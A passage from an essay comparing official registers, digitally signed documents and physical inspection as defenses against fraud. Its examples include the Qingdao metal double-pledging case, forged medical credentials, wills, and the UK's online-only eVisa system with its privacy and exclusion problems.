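Companies House does not yet verify the people who submit filings. It plans to, but the law firm Bristows reports in its *ECCTA update* that this has been delayed until November 2026 at the earliest.

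The next step would be for the registry to ask the existing directors before it records a new director or removes an old one. Either side in a boardroom dispute could then block a valid change, so the registry would need to mark the entry as disputed and leave the decision to a court. A lender that saw the mark would have more reason than the Froom lender had to ask questions before paying out.

### The same metal, thirteen banks

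A warehouse gives a receipt to whoever stores goods there, and traders borrow against the goods by handing the receipt to a bank. In 2014 banks found that Chen Jihong, a minerals trader at the Chinese port of Qingdao, had repeatedly used the same cargoes as security. His company, Dezheng Resources, raised 3.6 billion yuan, about $520 million, from 13 banks. Chen received a 23-year prison sentence, according to a report from the International Chamber of Commerce. AJOT's *Qingdao Port says about 100,000 tonnes of metal involved* reports that the port operator put the metal involved at about 300,000 tonnes of alumina, 20,000 tonnes of copper and up to 80,000 tonnes of aluminum.

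Document checks may not have helped in this case. According to Legal Business Online, investigators looked at whether the trader had obtained several receipts because an affiliate managed logistics in part of the port. If so, each receipt could have been genuine, with the right stamp from the right office. The metals industry responded by adding security features to its receipts, according to Metal Bulletin's *The biggest warehouse frauds of recent times*. These features may stop forgeries, like the fake nickel receipts in another case the magazine describes, but they can't stop a warehouse from issuing two genuine receipts for the same metal.

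Pledges of metal are among the records best suited to a register, which guards against pledging the same metal twice much as it guards against selling a house twice. The first bank records its pledge, and the second bank finds the entry before lending. If the trader asks to remove the first pledge, the registrar can check with the first bank, which has good reason to object.

A register of lenders' claims works only if there is a single register and lenders have to use it. After Qingdao, the World Bank's Lai Jinchang criticized China for splitting its register between the central bank and another agency, according to South China Morning Post's *World Bank urges Beijing to license collateral management firms* (2014). A lender who searched only one part could miss a claim in the other. The Dalian Commodity Exchange is stricter about the standard receipts used in its market, and nobody may pledge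 one without registering the pledge at the exchange.

China has also opened a national center in Shanghai for registering and searching commodity receipts, according to Xinde Marine News. Its backers included the Shanghai Futures Exchange and large logistics companies. China Daily's *Warehouse receipts are reshaping China's commodity trade* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the receipt registration company NCWR was still making the Yangtze River Delta its priority for the year. Coverage elsewhere was therefore probably incomplete.

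No register can show that the metal is in the warehouse. Global Trade Review's *China aluminium fraud allegations suggest lessons not learned from Qingdao* describes a trader that financed aluminum in Guangdong province and then found much less there than it expected. A dishonest warehouse could also enter one pile under two lot numbers, much as the Nairobi plot got two titles. The bank therefore has to send someone to weigh the metal and match it to the entry, and the borrower shouldn't choose that person.

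### Licenses and degrees

Medical licenses suit a register well because one regulator grants them and can suspend them overnight. A certificate on the wall doesn't show whether the license is still valid. In Britain, anyone can look up a doctor for free in the General Medical Council's online register. A fake doctor who uses a real doctor's name will pass that search, but a hospital can catch the fraud by also checking identity or calling the doctor's previous employer.

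Forged documents matter most when somebody first joins a register. Zholia Alemi got onto the British medical register in the 1990s with a forged degree from New Zealand and worked as a psychiatrist for about two decades. Anyone who looked her up found a registered doctor. The regulator could have prevented this by asking the university directly, once, before registering her.

Degrees, by contrast, almost never change after the university awards them, so a digitally signed certificate works without a central register. Each university would have the authority to sign its own graduates' certificates.

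The signature would not show whether the university is legitimate. Degree mills sell genuine certificates from institutions that teach nothing, and they could sign those certificates too. Employers would therefore need a register of recognized universities that includes each one's public key. This register would be far shorter than a register of graduates and would contain no personal data.

### Contracts, wills and papers from abroad

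No official is present when two people make a private contract, so requiring everyone to register their contracts would produce an enormous file of unverified claims. It would also expose their business to the state. The benefit would be small, because a contract generally binds only the people who made it, and each of them can keep a copy. Ownership of a house or a pledge over copper affects strangers, who need somewhere to look it up.

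Someone who must rely on another person's contract, such as a lender shown a valuable supply agreement, should call the other party to it at a number they find independently. If the contract has no electronic signatures to check, an examiner has to compare handwriting and copies.

Wills are harder to protect because people may change them in private until they die, and after that they can't confirm which one is genuine. A court decides which will is valid only after the death. A register can narrow the problem without revealing what a will says. In the Netherlands, notaries report the wills they make to a central register, which shows after a death which notary has the latest one. If an heir produces a later notarial will that isn't listed, it is suspicious. That inference is weaker in a country such as England, which accepts handwritten wills kept at home.

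A foreign birth certificate usually has a competent registrar, but the registrar may not answer an English employer's email. Many countries attach an apostille, a certificate created by a 1961 treaty, which authenticates the signature and seal on a public document but not its contents. An official signature that software can check, like the one in a passport's chip, is better where it exists. Contacting the home government may be dangerous for refugees, so inspecting the document and interviewing the person may be the only checks available.

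### Verdicts

| Record | One competent body? | Few, known editors? | Query when needed? | Someone to ask first? | Best defense | What people could still fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK immigration status | Yes | Yes | Usually, though errors and login faults interfere | Yes, but the Home Office doesn't always ask | Register, with signed extracts as a backup | The identity of the person using the code |
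| A UK company's existence | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, because the company is new | Register | A founder's identity |
| A UK company's directors | No, the company appoints them | Partly | Yes | Yes, the existing directors | Register, plus a call to a known director | A new director's authority |
| Pledges of stored metal | Yes, if registration is compulsory | Yes | Yes | Yes, the earlier lender | Register | A lender's consent to release its pledge |
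| The metal itself | Only the warehouse, which may have ties to the borrower | No | Only through the warehouse | No | Inspecting the goods | The amount, or its lot number |
| Professional licenses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for newcomers | Register | The degree behind the first entry, or a real doctor's identity |
| Degrees | Each university for its own | Yes | Sometimes | Seldom needed | Signed document, plus a register of universities | A whole university |
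| Private contracts | No | No | No | The other party | Signatures and comparing copies | Signatures and altered pages |
| Wills | A court, after death | No | Seldom | No | Inspection, helped by a register of where wills are | A later handwritten will |
| Foreign documents | Usually, but abroad | Hard to tell | Seldom | Seldom | Signed document if available, otherwise inspection | Most ordinary papers |

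Among the records suited to a register, immigration status has the weakest case. It meets the formal conditions about as well as a medical license does, but errors harm people who often have no other proof of their status, and the registrar may be their opponent.

### Privacy and state power

The registrar can learn something from each query, such as where a migrant is looking for work or a flat. Checks that are easy to make also get used beyond their original purpose. Godin and Ozkul (2026) interviewed 40 migrants for *From physical documents to eVisas*, and one reported that supermarket staff had asked for a share code as proof of identity for buying alcohol.

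In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced a digital identity scheme meant partly to curb illegal working. Amnesty International UK warned of new risks of discrimination, and Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, dropped the mandatory scheme in July 2026 (Hazell, 2026, *Digital ID scrapped and ECHR jurisdiction in the Court of Appeal*). By November the Home Office was considering live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events for immigration enforcement (IBTimes UK, 2026, *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*). Such cameras need photographs to compare faces against, and an official register with a portrait of every holder would be a convenient source.

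Document checks also put privacy at risk. A letting agent who keeps copies of passports holds the names, birth dates and passport numbers that an impostor needs, and anyone who gets into the agent's mailbox can take them all. A register can reveal much less. An employer checking whether someone may work can be shown just a yes or no and a photograph, and the register can either delete the record of the query or show it to the person concerned.

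A rule against other uses protects people from nosy landlords better than from governments, since a later parliament can repeal it. Where people have reason to fear the registrar, a signed document that a phone can check offline is safer, because the issuer never learns that anyone checked it.

### People without a phone or a signal

Ruth doesn't need a smartphone to prove she owns her house, because Daniel's conveyancer looks her up in the register. An eVisa holder has to log in to prove their status, and some can't. In spring 2026, the3million heard from the child of a visually impaired man who lived alone and whose family could not link his visa to his account. Another person got an error message at the airport and found that the app required a second device. By the time their husband, who was at work, had generated the code on his laptop, the gate had closed. Of 26 people who reported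 trouble proving their status to airlines and other carriers that quarter, seven were refused boarding or could not travel as planned.

These reports come from people who sought out a campaign group, so they can't show how common these problems are. The Home Office argued in court that the claimants had overstated the problems. The border inspector called the introduction of eVisas "highly commendable", according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Border inspector commends implementation of eVisas and ETAs*. Abolishing the cards had saved £28 million by the end of 2025, and the number of staff working on them fell from 320 to two.

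Supporters of registers can also point out that relying on papers excludes people. In the Windrush scandal, Commonwealth citizens who had lived legally in Britain for decades lost jobs and homes because they couldn't produce documents. the3million compares the eVisa failures to Windrush, since in both cases people had rights they could not prove. A good register would have helped the Windrush victims if officials had to search it for them and could not treat a missing record as proof against them.

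The best way to avoid excluding people who struggle with online checks is to have the checker and the state do the work. An employer could phone an office, or a migrant could go to a counter and leave with a letter. If one eVisa holder in a hundred needed this and each case cost £50, the total would be £5 million, well below the savings from abolishing cards. In *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026), the High Court dismissed a challenge to the online-only policy, so the government may do without a backup, but the judge accepted that people could legitimately disagree about whether one was needed.

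### Poor states and independent records

In a country with weak land records, officials would have to settle the old claims plot by plot, as they would in Bihar, before a computerized register could be reliable. That work costs far more than the software.

It is cheaper to start with facts that the state creates itself, such as new medical licenses or newly granted plots, because these need no historical investigation and officials can limit new entries to what they can handle. The technology can be simple. A clerk who reads from a ledger over the phone lets people query the record, and does more against forged licenses than a smart card that nobody can read. Old rights can stay under the old rules until somebody has checked them. This leaves poor farmers exposed to forged deeds for longer, but a wrong entry that the law treated as conclusive would leave them worse off.

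Some records are still valuable because the state doesn't control them. The EU's border system now logs entries and exits in a database instead of stamping passports. Pasola reports in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban* that growing numbers of British travelers were complaining in November 2026 of being falsely accused of overstaying. A passport stamp would have let them show when they left. The man whose eVisa the Home Office withdrew had a letter the department had sent him before his holiday, and the court enforced the promise in it.

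Registers and independent papers can coexist if the law lets people use one to challenge the other. A registry should give the people it records a dated, signed copy of each entry about them, and a court should accept that copy as evidence that the entry once existed. The state could still change the law, but it could no longer deny what its own record had contained.

### Combining the three defenses

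The register would hold the current facts, and its keeper would issue signed extracts for people to use when the register can't be reached. Groups supporting migrants proposed a similar arrangement for eVisas, such as a QR code. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office replied in December 2023 that it would not "compromise on the real-time aspect", because every check had to show a person's status at that moment.

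The Home Office is right that an extract can go out of date, but the number that are wrong at any moment depends on how long extracts last. Suppose 1% of the ten million holders lost their status early each year, and everyone carried an extract valid for seven days. At any moment, at most about 1,900 people would hold one that was wrong. An employer's live check also goes out of date. Real-time checks are worth requiring for a house sale, where one out-of-date answer can cost the whole price. They are harder to justify for a flight home, particularly as the airline could use the live system when it worked and the extract when it didn't.

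Extracts would help when a phone is dead or a login fails, but not when the record was wrong from the start. Someone must be able to correct such records quickly, and the Home Office has shown that it can. According to Computer Weekly, the judge in the eVisa case noted that it sometimes fixed errors relatively fast once lawyers threatened to sue.

The law also needs a rule for when the register and the document disagree. In a house sale the register should take precedence, because Daniel can wait while his conveyancer finds out why they differ. If the register contradicts a valid extract held by a traveler at an airport gate, staff should make a phone call before refusing the traveler, unless the register shows that officials had already told the traveler about the change.

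Inspection would cover what neither a register nor a signature can verify, such as copper in a warehouse, a handwritten will, or a birth certificate from a country whose record offices have burned down. Examiners would have far fewer documents to judge, and a larger share of them would be worth a careful look. A false alarm would then matter less, provided the examiner could ask for more evidence instead of rejecting the person on the spot.
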